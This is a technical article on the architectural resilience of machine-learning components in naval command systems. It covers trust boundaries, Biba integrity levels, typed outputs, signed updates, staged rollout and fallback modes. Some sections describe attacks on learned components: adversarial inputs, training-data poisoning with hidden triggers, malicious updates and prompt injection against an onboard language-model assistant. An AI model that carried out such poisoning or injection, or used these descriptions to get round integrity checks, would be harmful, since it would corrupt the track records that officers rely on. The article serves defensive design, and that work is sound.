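# Architectural resilience for machine-learning components in naval command systems: trust boundaries, independent cross-checks and exercised fallback modes

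## What a naval command system does and where machine learning sits in it

A combat management system is the software that connects a warship's sensors, operators and weapons and maintains a shared picture of the aircraft, ships and submarines around the ship. Engineers have traditionally written its behaviour as explicit rules, but navies and their suppliers are now adding learned components, whose behaviour comes from training on data. Some find vessels in camera images, while others classify underwater sounds or help to separate missiles and drones from harmless radar returns. A learned component can give a wrong answer without any outward sign of a fault, and an opponent can try to cause such errors.

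Architectural resilience means arranging the rest of the system so that a wrong answer from a machine-learning component does limited damage. Designers place trust boundaries where data or commands pass between parts that deserve different degrees of trust, and the system must check whatever crosses them before using it. They add cross-checks, which compare a component's output with evidence obtained another way. They also keep fallback modes, which are defined ways of doing a necessary task without the learned component. How much each measure helps depends on where the learned component sits in the chain from the first radar echo to the order to fire.

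### From first echo to order

*Role of cognition in a future naval combat management system* (Ponsford, 2018), an introduction for Canada's defence research agency, describes the system as an aid whose three core functions are to observe, analyse and act. Military planners divide the same work into finding a target, fixing its location, tracking it, choosing a weapon, engaging and assessing the result. Ponsford notes that an interruption at any stage interrupts the whole process. The example of an aircraft approaching a frigate shows what happens at each step.

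The frigate's radar sends out pulses and measures the energy that returns from each small cell of range and bearing. It reports a detection where the energy exceeds a threshold. Lowering the threshold produces more false detections from waves, rain and birds, while raising it causes the radar to miss more small or distant objects.

A single detection could be anything. The tracking software therefore predicts where a real object would appear on the next sweep and looks for a new detection near that spot. Suppose the aircraft is 40 km away and closing at 250 metres per second, and the radar sweeps every four seconds. The prediction is 39.0 km. If the radar then measures 39.2 km, the software blends the two figures:

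new estimate = prediction + K × (measurement − prediction)

K lies between 0 and 1 and is larger when the measurement is more reliable than the prediction. With K at 0.5, the new estimate is 39.1 km. After several such matches, the system opens a track, which is its running record of one contact's position, motion, identity and history. Every later stage works on tracks, not echoes, so it inherits any mistake made here, such as merging two aircraft into one track, with no indication of where the mistake arose.

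Identification adds to the track the kind of object (airliner, fighter, drone, missile) and its allegiance (friendly, neutral, hostile or unknown). The evidence for an aircraft includes its reply to a coded radio challenge, its radar signals, its height and speed, and whether it keeps to a civil air route. For surface contacts, it also includes the identity and position that ships broadcast over the Automatic Identification System (AIS), which may be false.

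Threat evaluation then ranks the tracks by danger. It commonly uses the time to the closest point of approach and the contact's distance from the ship at that moment. If r is the contact's position relative to the ship and v its relative velocity, the time is −(r·v)/|v|². The ranking also depends on the identity in the track record, because an airliner and a missile on the same course belong at opposite ends of the list. Weapon assignment pairs each of the highest-ranked threats with a gun, missile, jammer or decoy that can deal with it in time, given what the ship has left and what it is already engaging.

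Operators in the operations room, which the US Navy calls the combat information center, confirm or change a contact's identity and may hail it by radio. The commanding officer, or an officer with delegated authority, decides whether to fire, but chooses among contacts that the software has already detected, labelled and ranked. If the software labels a missile "airliner", the missile may never reach the part of the display where somebody would question it. Ponsford's account, in which the software supplies objective recommendations and the commander takes the action, describes a real division of roles but leaves out this earlier influence.

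Earlier digital systems handled much of this chain with "if, then, else" rules. Ponsford observes that such rules need prior knowledge of the environment and the threat, so they suit a conventional opponent better than one that improvises. Learned components are attractive mainly because training can capture patterns that nobody has managed to write down as rules. For the same reason, their errors are harder to foresee from reading the software.

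### Combat system, bridge and shore headquarters

The combat system consists of the combat management system and the sensors and weapons it serves. A warship's bridge has its own navigation radar, electronic charts, AIS and GNSS receiver, which watchstanders use to avoid collision and grounding. GNSS refers to the satellite navigation systems, including GPS, that supply both position and time. A false contact on the bridge may cause a needless turn, and a missed one may cause a collision, but neither leads directly to a weapon being fired.

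Maritime operations centres are headquarters, traditionally on land, from which a fleet commander's staff direct many ships. The staff work on questions about fuel, weather, logistics and the enemy's next move, and they often have more time to examine an answer than a frigate's crew does. GovCIO Media's *Inside the Navy’s Push for Resilient, AI-Enabled Command Centers* (2026) reports that the US Navy is moving these centres away from vulnerable fixed sites. Portable versions under consideration range from a few cases on an aircraft to seven shipping containers.

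Evidence about one system may not apply to another. A good record for a camera system on the bridge is little evidence of how well a classifier ranks missiles, and a planning tool ashore can tolerate delays that would make a shipboard tool useless.

### Learned components on order, on trial and in use

Navies publish little about how these components perform, and most public descriptions come from the companies that sell them.

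The plainest example is the Intelligent Perception System, which the US Navy has ordered from Applied Intuition for five Arleigh Burke-class destroyers (Naval Today, *Five Arleigh Burke-class destroyers to get AI vessel detection tech*, 2026). Deployment had not begun when the order became public in October. The system uses images from shipboard cameras and infrared sensors to detect, track and classify vessels. Bridge watchstanders will see overlays on the image and alerts about vessels on potentially dangerous trajectories, and will be responsible for acting on them. The combat information center will receive the classes and predicted movements of the same vessels, so the system supports both navigation and combat. It also produces machine-readable records of surface contacts for sharing across the fleet, so a wrong classification could remain on record after the watch ends and reach other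 ships.

Its training data came partly from an earlier prototype, the Data Edge Collection Kit, which by Applied Intuition's count gathered thousands of hours of recordings aboard ships. DefenseScoop's *Navy program turns ships into continuous data pipelines for AI development* (2026) quotes the company's head of defence comparing the approach to driverless cars, where a continuous supply of road data feeds each new version. The comparison holds for data collection but is weaker for combat, because adversaries, unlike most road users, may change their designs to avoid recognition.

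The best-known American combat system is Aegis, which links radar, command software and missiles on US destroyers and cruisers. Lockheed Martin's *How AI is Training Radars on Emerging Drone Threats* (2026) states that Aegis now includes machine-learning algorithms that help it to detect threats, track them and identify the best defensive weapon. Specialists ashore process recorded mission data and use the results to update files of "weights", the numerical settings that training adjusts. According to the company, one such update improves the radar's ability to tell true threats from other tracks, and an update that took weeks now takes hours. Navy operators act on the resulting cleaner picture and the suggested weapon. The developer's description gives no error rates. It also does not specify how far the weapon choice depends on the learned weights, which is the most important point for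 safety.

At RIMPAC 2026, a multinational exercise off Hawaii, SensorMAX software monitored underwater sound for signs of a submarine. The sound came from sonobuoys, which are floating underwater microphones, dropped by two MH-60R helicopters; the trial did not cover a ship's own sonar. Lockheed Martin (2026), the software's developer, says that aircrew could manage up to eight sonobuoy feeds at once, double the earlier capacity. The software gives the crew a continuous data stream to help them identify a target, and a ground station also receives information. When a new sound appeared, operators on the ground labelled it, retrained the model in under five minutes and sent the update back to the helicopter.

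The available performance figure also comes from the company. Fabey's *AI-enhanced sonar system proves effective in naval exercise* quotes a Lockheed Martin engineer who said that an earlier experiment against a standard training target cut the time to initial detection by seven and a half minutes, when the team had expected about five. A lower detection threshold would also bring earlier detections, but with more false ones, and the figure does not separate that effect from an improvement in the detector itself. The engineer considers SensorMAX ready for real operations, but US Navy officials were not discussing immediate plans for new anti-submarine technology.

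Rear Admiral Susan BryerJoyner told GovCIO Media that AI was already active in the operations centres in three ways: it condenses large volumes of data for analysts, gives commanders models of possible responses to an adversary's moves, and supports machine-to-machine exchanges that set off automated sequences of events. People act on the condensed data and the models, but other machines act on the machine-to-machine exchanges, and a person may see only the result.

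France is pursuing similar functions aboard ship. Naval News' *Inside Naval Group’s Next-Gen SETIS Combat Management System* (2026) describes a system that offers automated classification and identification aids, searches for abnormal behaviour, and recommends actions for identification and weapon engagement. The report, which followed a press trip, presents this as a next-generation system, not as equipment in service. Separately, the French Navy has been developing an onboard data hub. According to the navy's magazine, Cols Bleus (2025), AI in the hub correlates signals to establish the nature and position of threats, predicts their paths and proposes responses. The amphibious helicopter carrier *Tonnerre* left Toulon with such a hub on 3 February 2026 to test it in the exercise Orion 26 (Cols Bleus, 2026).

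Britain tried a similar arrangement in 2021. According to the UK government, an application called Startle gave live recommendations and alerts to sailors monitoring the air picture, and a second, Sycoiea, built on this by identifying the nearest threat and how best to deal with it. Janes reported that both were in the command spaces of the frigate HMS *Lancaster* and the destroyer HMS *Dragon* during a ten-nation live-fire exercise off north-west Scotland. Because one learned aid fed another, a wrong alert from Startle could have become a wrong priority in Sycoiea before an operator had judged either.

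### A frigate with a thousand air tracks a day

In an invented example, a frigate carries a learned classifier that labels 1,000 air tracks a day and mislabels 1% of them. The classifier writes each label into the track record, and threat evaluation uses it in ranking the contacts. An operator watches the top of the list, and the commanding officer decides whether to fire.

At 1,000 labels a day, an error rate of one per cent produces on average ten wrong labels a day, or 300 a month. If the errors were independent, the chance of a day without any would be 0.99 multiplied by itself 1,000 times, or about one in 23,000. The crew must therefore expect wrong labels every day.

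The consequences of these errors depend on how many tracks are real threats. Suppose that two of the 1,000 tracks are threats, that the only labels are "threat" and "harmless", and that the 1% error rate applies to both kinds of track. Then about ten harmless aircraft are labelled "threat" each day, alongside the two real threats, so only about one alarm in six is genuine. A threat is labelled "harmless" on average once in 50 days. That error is by far the more dangerous one for the frigate, but the people in an airliner are in more danger from a false alarm.

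An average error rate also doesn't show when the errors occur. Errors in learned components tend to cluster, because the same weather, place or type of aircraft confuses the classifier repeatedly. The frigate could have no errors for 29 days and 300 on the thirtieth, and the monthly rate would still be 1%. An opponent who understood this weakness would attack in the conditions that confuse the classifier.

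### How a learned component goes wrong

A classifier's error is harder to notice than a mechanical fault, which often stops the antenna or turns on a warning light. The wrong label appears in the usual format at the usual speed, and often with a high score. Many classifiers compute a raw number z for each class and convert these numbers into shares that add up to one, giving class i the share e^(zᵢ) / Σe^(zⱼ). If the frigate's classifier had three classes and computed 6 for airliner, 2 for military aircraft and 1 for missile, the display would show airliner at 97.6%. That figure reflects how far airliner leads the other two. It can be read as the chance of being right only if a check on comparable data has shown that about 98 of every 100 labels with such a score are correct. Language models in operations centres can also make confident errors, in the form of fluent statements that the data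 do not support. Reducing these "hallucinations" is a top priority for the US Navy, according to BryerJoyner in GovCIO Media's *Inside the Navy’s Push for Trustworthy AI at the Tactical Edge*.

The formula also shows why unfamiliar conditions are a problem. The shares must add up to one across the listed classes, so a new kind of drone is still classified as an airliner, military aircraft or missile unless the engineers have provided for "none of these". Unusual heat haze, a different coastline or a repaired radar can also make familiar objects look different from anything in the training data. Johnson, Miller and colleagues (2021), in *Human-Machine Weapons Engagement Decisions*, a study at the US Naval Postgraduate School, stress that data must represent the situation in which the system will operate. This is difficult for a navy to meet because peacetime patrols supply plenty of data on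 airliners and very little on attacks. SensorMAX-style rapid retraining helps only after somebody has recognised a sound as new and knows what made it, so it doesn't help with the first encounter.

An opponent can also craft an input that a classifier mislabels, even though a human observer sees nothing odd. The classifier combines many measurements, and small changes to each can add up to a different label if they all push the result in the same direction. The object is real and the sensor works properly; the weakness is in the boundary the classifier learned between classes. Random noise rarely has this effect because its small changes mostly cancel out, so good performance in bad weather does not show that a classifier can withstand deliberate deception.

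Adversaries can also attack a model before it is deployed. Johnson and colleagues cite the concern that they may poison training sets with carefully crafted false examples, so that the model learns the wrong lesson. The frigate's classifier might then perform normally on every test and fail only on contacts with a particular feature. If the test data came from the same contaminated collection, a good score would not rule this out. Honest mistakes can have a similar result where operators label new sounds during a mission, because a wrong label goes into the next version of the model. Any link that carries updates is also another point an attacker can target.

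A learned component can also mislead the command system without making a mistake, because its input is deceptive. A small drone with a radar reflector can return the echo of a much larger aircraft, and a classifier that reports a large aircraft has read the echo correctly. There is a documented example from satellite navigation on ships generally, though not from a combat system. In June 2017 the US Coast Guard's navigation centre issued an alert about possible GPS interference in the Black Sea. More than 20 vessels were affected. Many reported identical or nearly identical positions, and the positions jumped between the true location and a false one. Ponsford concludes that this was almost certainly a coordinated spoofing attack, in which someone transmits counterfeit signals. The receivers were calculating correctly from false signals, so better training would not have helped. Only evidence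 from another source, such as a radar bearing to the coast, could have revealed the error.

Johnson and colleagues judge that the root causes of failures in AI-based decision aids may be difficult to detect, predict and prevent. Their study of future systems drew on literature, scenario analysis and discussions with specialists, so it supports a list of hazards but not an estimate of how often each occurs. They also warned that future systems might continue to learn in operation, and the technology has moved in that direction. Lockheed Martin says it is working with the Navy to bring the processing behind Aegis updates aboard the ship.

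### Why a ship differs from a data centre

Operators of a machine-learning service in a data centre can compare its answers with those of other copies, send doubtful cases to a larger model, call the engineers who built it, or restore an earlier version and accept the delay. A warship lacks these remedies, most of which require a working network and some time.

At sea the network may fail for several reasons at once. Babick, in *What a Destroyer XO Should Demand from Onboard AI in 2027*, lists limited bandwidth, satellite geometry, equipment failure and enemy interference. A ship may also stop transmitting by choice, because transmissions can reveal its position. Babick concludes that AI aboard must run locally, on approved hardware and without external dependencies. The article is opinion, but official plans are based on the same premise. *Navy develops strategy to weaponize data, AI* (Barrett,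 2026) reports that the US Navy's data and AI strategy of July 2026 includes a step for moving data from deployed platforms where communications are degraded. BryerJoyner likewise wants on-site computing and storage that keep working until the connection returns.

Local computing lets the ship keep working without a link to shore, but the crew may still have no expert help when a component fails. If the frigate's classifier begins to mislabel aircraft while the ship is across an ocean, the people who trained it may not learn of it for days. The crew must notice the fault, contain it and carry on with whatever is aboard. They may also be tired. Babick describes watchstanders who alternate six hours on and six hours off for weeks. The opponent can watch how the ship responds, then repeat whatever worked.

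Time is the tightest limit, because the curve of the Earth hides a low-flying missile from a ship's radar until it is close. For an antenna 25 metres above the sea and a missile at 5 metres, the radar horizon is about 30 km away. A missile travelling at 300 metres per second covers that distance in 100 seconds, and one at 1,000 metres per second in 30. Detection, tracking, identification, ranking, the decision and the flight of the defending weapon must all fit within that time. A speaker at a hearing of France's Assemblée nationale said that a few seconds pass between first detection of a missile and the order.

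Such intervals put pressure on the human decisions in the chain. The French Navy's AI strategy, *Stratégie d'Intelligence Artificielle pour la Guerre Navale* (2025), defines a mode called "man over the loop", in which a person supervises machines precise and autonomous enough to continue on their own. Johnson and colleagues expect operators to weigh the options when they have time, and engagement to become more automatic when a defence would otherwise come too late. The frigate's officers would then have the least opportunity to question a label when a wrong one would do the most harm.

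## Trust boundaries: what a learned component may read, write and trigger

Officers who have thirty seconds to deal with a missile cannot also check whether its track is labelled correctly. Designers therefore have to decide beforehand which parts of the system a wrong label can affect. They do this with trust boundaries, the points where the system checks what passes between its more and less trusted parts. For a learned component, the boundary covers the data it reads, the results it writes and the actions it can trigger in other software.

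Network segmentation, a related measure, controls which machines can connect. Alex Field, managing director of the vessel-tracking company Pole Star Defense, argues in RINA's *Building in better cyber resilience* that segmentation must isolate combat systems, navigation, propulsion and damage control, so that an intruder in one cannot move into the others. But a gateway between segments will still pass a wrong label if the message is well formed and comes from an authorised machine.

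Zero trust leaves the same gap. The network continuously verifies every user, device and data flow, and trusts nothing just because it is inside the perimeter. Verification shows which machine sent the label "airliner", but not whether the aircraft is one. According to Field, navies have begun with shore networks and uncrewed craft, and the extension to the combat networks of crewed warships is still maturing. Wright (2024), in *Detecting and Defending Against Malicious Attacks to Ship Sensors*, explains that zero trust moves firewalls and other controls close to the "protect surface", the smallest set of data and services that needs protection. Methods for modelling that surface were still in development.

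Secrecy levels guard against disclosure, not error. A top secret intelligence report can be wrong, and public AIS broadcasts are usually right. Limits on authority, such as a rule that only an officer may order fire, are also too narrow. The frigate's classifier has no authority over any weapon, but its label can keep a missile off the list from which the officer chooses.

### USS Yorktown, 1997

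The best-known naval failure of containment occurred on the cruiser USS *Yorktown* and involved no machine learning. The ship was the test bed for the US Navy's Smart Ship programme, which used shipboard PCs to reduce crew workload and running costs (Route Fifty, *Smart Ship inquiry a go*, 1998). On 21 September 1997, during manoeuvres off Cape Charles, Virginia, a petty officer calibrating a fuel valve entered a zero into a database. In the Navy's account, given in Route Fifty's *Navy* (1998), the database overflowed and the ship's local network crashed, along with 27 terminals. The ship was dead in the water for nearly three hours.

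Vice Admiral Henry Giffin attributed the loss of propulsion to a division by zero in a memorandum reported in Route Fifty's *Software glitches leave Navy Smart Ship dead in the water* (1998), but a critic named DiGiorgio said the failure was more complicated. Navy officials blamed human error and cleared Windows NT, as did the control system's designers in Route Fifty's *Control-system designers say newer version could have prevented LAN crash* (1998). An outside network engineer answered that nobody should be able to crash a computer by typing a zero, especially if the zero stands for a closed valve.

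Whichever program was at fault, the crew should have lost only one valve's reading because of a bad entry in its record. Instead, the database accepted the value, and its overflow stopped other machines that the propulsion depended on. Fleet officials said that administrators had been trained to bypass a bad data field and change the value. That may prevent the same mistake, but a different error could still spread to the propulsion in the same way.

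*Cyber Resilience for Navy Tactical Platforms* (Hershey, Daniel and Miller, 2019), an article from the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, contrasts the *Yorktown* with the destroyer USS *Abner Read*, which stayed afloat after a mine tore off its stern in 1943 and rejoined the war four months later. Nobody had required the ship to survive that particular damage, but its designers had divided the hull into watertight compartments. The article proposes two equivalents for software. The first is modularity, in which each subsystem is self-contained and communicates with others only through specified interfaces. The second is weak links, which are connections designed to break to stop an attack or failure from spreading, much as a fuse protects a circuit. The article argues from engineering practice and presents no measurements of how well these principles have worked at sea.

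Both principles are easiest to apply when a part stops or visibly misbehaves. International rules for integrated bridge systems, which Wright quotes, already require that the failure of one subsystem raise an alarm and not cause another to fail. Wright points out that a degraded sensor need not count as failed. Its built-in tests may detect no fault while its errors spread through the connected systems. A classifier that labels a missile as an airliner poses the same problem, so the boundary also needs rules about which data to trust.

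### The Biba integrity rules

Ken Biba set out such rules in MITRE's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977), a report for the US Air Force. Every active part of a system and every item of data receives an integrity level. For data, the level reflects the damage that an improper change could do; for a part, it reflects how far its users can trust it not to cause such damage. Write i(x) for the level of x. The strict version has three rules:

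- a part s may read an item o only if i(s) ≤ i(o);
- a part s may write to an item o only if i(o) ≤ i(s);
- a part s may call on another part t only if i(t) ≤ i(s).

High-integrity parts do not read lower-integrity data, and low-integrity parts do not write to higher-integrity records or trigger higher-integrity functions. Secrecy rules work in the opposite direction. A clerk with a low clearance may pass information up to a general but may not read the general's files. The report also proposed two looser policies, but Young notes in *Modeling Integrity* that only the strict one had much continuing influence.

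The rules also hold over a chain of steps. Suppose a part s reads item A and then writes item B. The reading rule gives i(s) ≤ i(A), and the writing rule gives i(B) ≤ i(s), so i(B) ≤ i(A). The same argument applies to each later step, so the level of a piece of information cannot rise, however many programs handle it.

Suppose that on the frigate, weapon assignment is level 3, tracks from the ship's own radar are level 2, and everything outsiders can influence, including AIS and reports from off the ship, is level 1. A classifier that reads both radar tracks and AIS must run at level 1, so its labels are also level 1. They remain level 1 even after software copies them into a database, averages them or displays them with a score of 97.6%. Threat evaluation runs at level 2, so it may not read them.

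The classifier would be useless if the strict policy had no exceptions. Engineers therefore add endorsement, in which a trusted check reads the low-integrity label, compares it with evidence that did not come from AIS, and writes a new item at the higher integrity level if the two agree. This check deliberately breaks the strict policy's reading rule and instead follows Biba's ring policy, which lets a component read anything but makes it responsible for validating what it reads.

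Endorsement concentrates the risk in the checking program. The MITRE report lists three requirements for an access-control program that also suit the endorsing check. Every crossing must go through it, it must be impossible to alter without authority, and its behaviour must be provably correct. A few hundred lines of fixed rules can come much closer to provable correctness than a large neural network can.

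Biba's rules protect a component from corruption by others but assume that it worked properly to begin with. Biba's report leaves components that are themselves faulty or malicious to program verification. Engineers can verify only limited properties of a large learned model, so the frigate's designers should keep the model's labels at level 1 even when it reads only the ship's own radar.

### A boundary around the frigate's classifier

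The operating system first needs to give the classifier its own region of memory and a fixed share of processor time, say 400 milliseconds in each four-second radar sweep. If the classifier overruns, the operating system interrupts it, and the tracker starts the next sweep on schedule. The track records remain intact even if the classifier corrupts its own memory. Separate processors give stronger isolation, though a shared power supply or cooling system can still stop both processors.

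A learned component's output should be narrow and typed, meaning that each message contains only specified fields with specified kinds of value. A small program at the boundary checks each field. In the invented design below, no field can hold a command or free text.

| Field | Permitted value | If the test fails |
|---|---|---|
| Track number | A track that is open now | Discard the message |
| Class | One of the listed types, or "none of these" | Discard the message |
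| Score | A number from 0 to 1 | Discard the message |
| Time of the input data | No more than eight seconds ago | Mark the label as stale |
| Model version | The version approved for this ship | Discard the message and alert the crew |

These tests would catch errors like the one with the valve, such as a score of 40 or a label for a track that no longer exists. An "airliner" label on a missile, with a score of 0.976, would pass all of them, so the designers must also restrict the effects a well-formed label can have.

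The classifier cannot write to weapon assignment or call it. A "threat" label may bring a track to an operator's notice, but it may not set the track's allegiance to hostile, because the classifier gives that label to about ten harmless aircraft a day. A "harmless" label may not move a track down the list until the endorsing check agrees. Until then, the track keeps the rank set by its course, speed and closest point of approach.

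The system also logs each label and the input data behind it. Without that data, investigators cannot tell whether the classifier misread a good radar return or correctly read a deceptive one. At one megabyte per label, 1,000 labels a day take up only one gigabyte. The classifier's software must not be able to edit this log.

Finally, the crew needs an off switch for the classifier that leaves everything else running. When they use it, the class field shows "not classified", and detection, tracking and ranking by motion continue. This works only if no other program waits for a label before it proceeds, so engineers have to check for such dependencies before the ship sails.

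Much of this design matches civilian advice in CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), joint guidance from nine security agencies in seven countries. Operational technology means the computers that control physical equipment, such as water-treatment works and power plants. The agencies ask operators to log the inputs and outputs of AI components under an identity distinct from those of people and ordinary machines. Suppliers should let the operator disable AI features. Any process that uses AI should be able to revert to conventional automation or manual control, and operators should set performance thresholds below which it does so. The agencies also want limits on AI that controls equipment without a person involved.

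CISA and its partners prefer a "push" design, in which the control network sends out the data the AI needs and the AI has no standing access back in. Transfers to business networks are one-way. This suits a predictive-maintenance model, because its advice can reach an engineer by another path a day later. The frigate's classifier, however, has to return its answer within seconds to the system that supplied the data. Because it needs a return path, even if a narrow one, the naval design depends more heavily on the typed message and the endorsing check. The guidance is voluntary, addresses critical infrastructure and includes no trial of these measures aboard a warship.

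### Updates, retraining data and a change of supplier

A boundary around the running classifier does little good if an attacker can replace the classifier itself. Wright judges that attacks on ship sensor systems are most likely to come from insiders who introduce malware through software and firmware updates. This malware can lie dormant until a particular date, position or signal activates it. Field calls over-the-air updates of combat systems operationally transformative, but says they require rigorous supply-chain assurance because commercial hardware and third-party code are replacing custom-built systems that had no outside connection.

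Digital signing protects a model file from tampering during delivery. The developer computes a short digest of the file and signs it with a private key. The ship recomputes the digest and checks it against the signature with the matching public key. Changing even one weight changes the digest, so the ship rejects the file. A navy can also require a signature from its own test authority, so that compromising the supplier is not enough to get a malicious model accepted. Signatures confirm where a model came from and that nobody altered it on the way, but not that it is any good, since a developer who has unknowingly trained on poisoned data will sign the result in good faith.

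Retraining data need their own trust boundary. When the SensorMAX team labelled a new underwater sound during RIMPAC and retrained the model in under five minutes, information travelled from the sea to a recording, then to a label, a training set and a model. By Biba's chain argument, the new model should be trusted no more than the sound. An opponent who can play sounds into the water could contribute to the training set. A sensible endorsing check is to require that the retrained model still recognise a fixed set of test recordings, which nobody on the mission can alter, before it replaces the old one.

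Releasing a new version in stages limits the damage from faults that testing misses. CISA and its partners advise operators to begin on test equipment, continue on realistic systems outside live service, and only then move into production. On the frigate, a useful last stage is to run the new version in parallel on live data while sending its labels only to the log. If its error rate had doubled from 1% to 2%, it would make about 20 errors a day instead of 10, and analysts who knew the right answers would soon notice. Measuring the rate of missed threats takes far longer. Showing with 95% confidence that it is below 1% requires roughly 300 consecutive correct labels on real threats, or 150 days at two threats a day. A fault that appears only on contacts with one particular feature might not show up even then.

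The ship must therefore keep the previous approved version and its settings aboard, and be able to roll back to them without a link to shore. Hershey and colleagues recommend read-only drives and master disks for recovery, and want crews to be able to reload one affected part without losing the rest.

The supplier can also change the model or stop providing it. Wei and Shu (2026), in *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*, cite the 2026 dispute between the AI company Anthropic and the Pentagon over restrictions on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, in which the Pentagon came to treat the company as a supply-chain risk. They propose that armed forces keep routing, escalation rules, logs and the authorisation of actions in their own software, and treat each supplier's model as a replaceable part. All models would deliver results in a common format, the armed forces would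 decide when to upgrade, and no output could trigger an action by itself. Their test for a purchase is whether the mission could continue if a supplier changed its policy, withdrew its service or failed certification.

This argument is conceptual and has no experiment behind it. A common format also makes replacing a model look easier than it is. Two classifiers can both send "airliner, 0.9" even though, at that score, one is right 90% of the time and the other 70%. After a swap, the navy must measure the new model's errors and reset every threshold that depends on its scores.

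### How MIL-STD-882E grades software

The US military has a formal way to give credit for containment. *MIL-STD-882E* (2012) is the US Department of Defense's standard for system safety, and the current edition, the Air Force's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023), is the same standard with Change 1, dated 27 September 2023. For hardware, engineers combine the severity of an accident with its probability. The 2012 text rejects this method for software, because past data cannot supply a failure probability for a program written for one application. According to a presentation to the NDIA, a US defence industry association, analysts who lack supporting evidence conventionally set that probability to one, which means they assume the software will fail.

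Engineers instead combine severity with the software's degree of control over the hazard to get a criticality index from 1, the most demanding, to 5. The table gives the index for catastrophic accidents, which include any that cause a death.

| Control category | Role of the software | Index |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous | Controls hazardous equipment, with no assured chance of safe intervention | 1 |
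| 2. Semi-autonomous | Controls it, but independent safety mechanisms have time to act; or shows information on which an operator must act at once | 1 |
| 3. Redundant fault tolerant | Issues commands that someone or something else must complete, or informs critical decisions, with redundant, independent safeguards for each hazard | 2 |
| 4. Influential | Gives an operator safety-related information, but avoiding the accident does not depend on the operator's action | 3 |
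| 5. No safety impact | Has no control over the hazard and supplies no significant safety information | 5 |

At index 1, the programme must analyse the requirements, architecture, design and code, and do in-depth safety testing. At index 2 it no longer has to analyse the code, and at index 3 it doesn't have to analyse the design either. If the frigate's classifier could start an engagement by itself, it would be in category 1. If an operator has to react immediately to its display, it is in category 2, but the index for a fatal accident is still 1. Only redundant, independent safeguards relax the index to 2.

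An independent safeguard lowers the classifier's grade because an error by the classifier is no longer enough to cause the accident. This matters especially for learned software because it shifts effort from the classifier to the safeguard. Code analysis, which is no longer required at index 2, reveals little about a classifier whose behaviour depends on millions of trained weights. Under the standard, a safeguard that exists to mitigate a catastrophic hazard is itself safety-critical, and engineers can analyse it line by line if it consists of fixed rules. The lower grade is not justified if the safeguard shares the classifier's weaknesses.

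The scheme has gaps for this purpose. It covers unintentional harm, which clearly includes firing on an airliner, but a failure to notice an enemy missile fits less well. According to a 2023 presentation to the NDIA, the standard contained no guidance on AI or machine learning. DeLuca and Vega (2024), in *MIL-STD-882E*, reported that Change 1 supported a plan to reduce civilian harm, and that a working group had found 62 gaps in the standard and might produce a new edition. Meanwhile, the Pentagon has been teaching an addition to the standard. DeLuca and Vega (2024), in *Workforce Development*, outline a course for safety engineers that includes a criticality index and required tasks specifically for machine learning.

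### A fusion component that needs every sensor

A learned fusion component combines radar, cameras, intercepted radio signals, AIS and off-board reports into one picture. It needs the unreliable sources too, since a ship whose AIS position disagrees with its radar echo deserves attention. Field recommends treating AIS as adversarial data and hardening the picture through multi-sensor fusion with confidence scores. If a single learned component does all the fusing, following this advice means that it processes the adversarial data together with the data from every other source.

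None of Biba's policies works well for a learned component that uses AIS messages, which are level 1, to build the fused picture. Under the strict policy, the component must run at level 1, so the whole fused picture is level 1 and threat evaluation may not read it. Under the "low-water mark" policy, a component may read lower-level data, but its own level then drops to match. This one would drop to level 1 when it read its first AIS message and stay there until a restart. The ring policy would allow it to read everything, but only if it validates what it reads, and nobody can yet prove that a large learned model does so.

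A workable compromise is to keep the conventional tracker, which uses only the ship's own radar, and let it write the level-2 tracks. The fusion component reads copies of those tracks along with its other sources and publishes its results as a separate layer. Threat evaluation adopts a fused identity only after endorsement, and it always has the radar tracks, even if the fusion component fails or an opponent deceives it.

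Designers can also label each result with the lowest level of any source that contributed to it, an auditing idea that the MITRE report describes as a measure of possible corruption. This works when a position comes from radar alone and an identity comes partly from AIS. But a component that blends every source into every result will mark everything as level 1, so the operator cannot use the labels to distinguish between results. Rerunning the fusion without AIS is more informative. If the component still identifies the contact as an airliner, the identification did not depend on the AIS broadcast. With five sources, leaving out each in turn takes five extra runs, and the method can still miss two false sources that support each other.

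The compromise is weakest for a contact that the radar cannot detect. A small drone, for example, might appear only when the software combines a faint camera image with a radio signal. The crew then has only the fused track, with no level-2 track to fall back on. The fusion component should still be allowed to raise an alert, and the display should show that the ship's radar has not confirmed the contact.

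### A language-model assistant that reads outside messages

A language model receives its instructions and the text it works on as one sequence of words, and nothing in that sequence reliably separates the two. In a prompt injection attack, someone exploits this by placing wording in a message or document that the model then treats as an instruction. CISA and its partners list prompt injection among the security risks specific to AI.

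Suppose an assistant aboard the frigate summarises text messages from merchant ships and can add notes to track records. A vessel sends a message worded so that the assistant records the vessel as a fishing boat. The ship's records now contain an outsider's claim attributed to a trusted program. Filters that look for suspicious wording may stop some attempts, but the attacker can keep rephrasing. Removing any path from the messages to the records is a firmer defence.

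The low-water mark policy suits this case better than it suits fusion. The assistant's level falls to 1 when it opens an outside message, and from then on it can neither write to the track record nor call any function above level 1. Biba's report criticizes this policy because a part can lock itself out of records it needs and recover only by restarting, but for an assistant a restart only means a new session with an empty memory.

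Designers can also split the work between two models. One reads the messages and returns only typed fields, such as a position, a time and one of ten message types. The other can use the ship's functions but receives only these fields, not the original text. A pair of coordinates cannot carry an instruction, although the position may still be false. A message that fits none of the ten types goes to a person.

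A learned component can still influence orders through the officer who reads its output. A summary that leaves out a warning can mislead an officer, who then gives an order with full authority, and no rule about software can prevent that. Displaying the original message beside the summary helps when the officer has time to read both. The agencies advise that language models almost certainly should not make safety decisions for operational technology. An assistant that can read secret plans and transmit messages also needs secrecy rules, because an attacker could try to make it send those plans out.

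### The cost in speed and accuracy

The objection to these restrictions is that checks take time and that a system which withholds information from its own software will make worse decisions. Field acknowledges that real-time demands, older equipment and poor connections make zero trust difficult to engineer on ships, and that existing ships often lack the computing power and cooling for continuous fusion.

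The delay a check adds depends on whether it needs new data. Testing the fields of a message might take 50 milliseconds, or about 0.2% of the 30 seconds that the fastest missile in the earlier example allows. Waiting for one more radar sweep takes four seconds, or 13%. Designers can therefore include many checks on data the system already has, but very few that need a new observation. Defensive preparations can continue during either kind of check, because the radar track reaches threat evaluation without a label.

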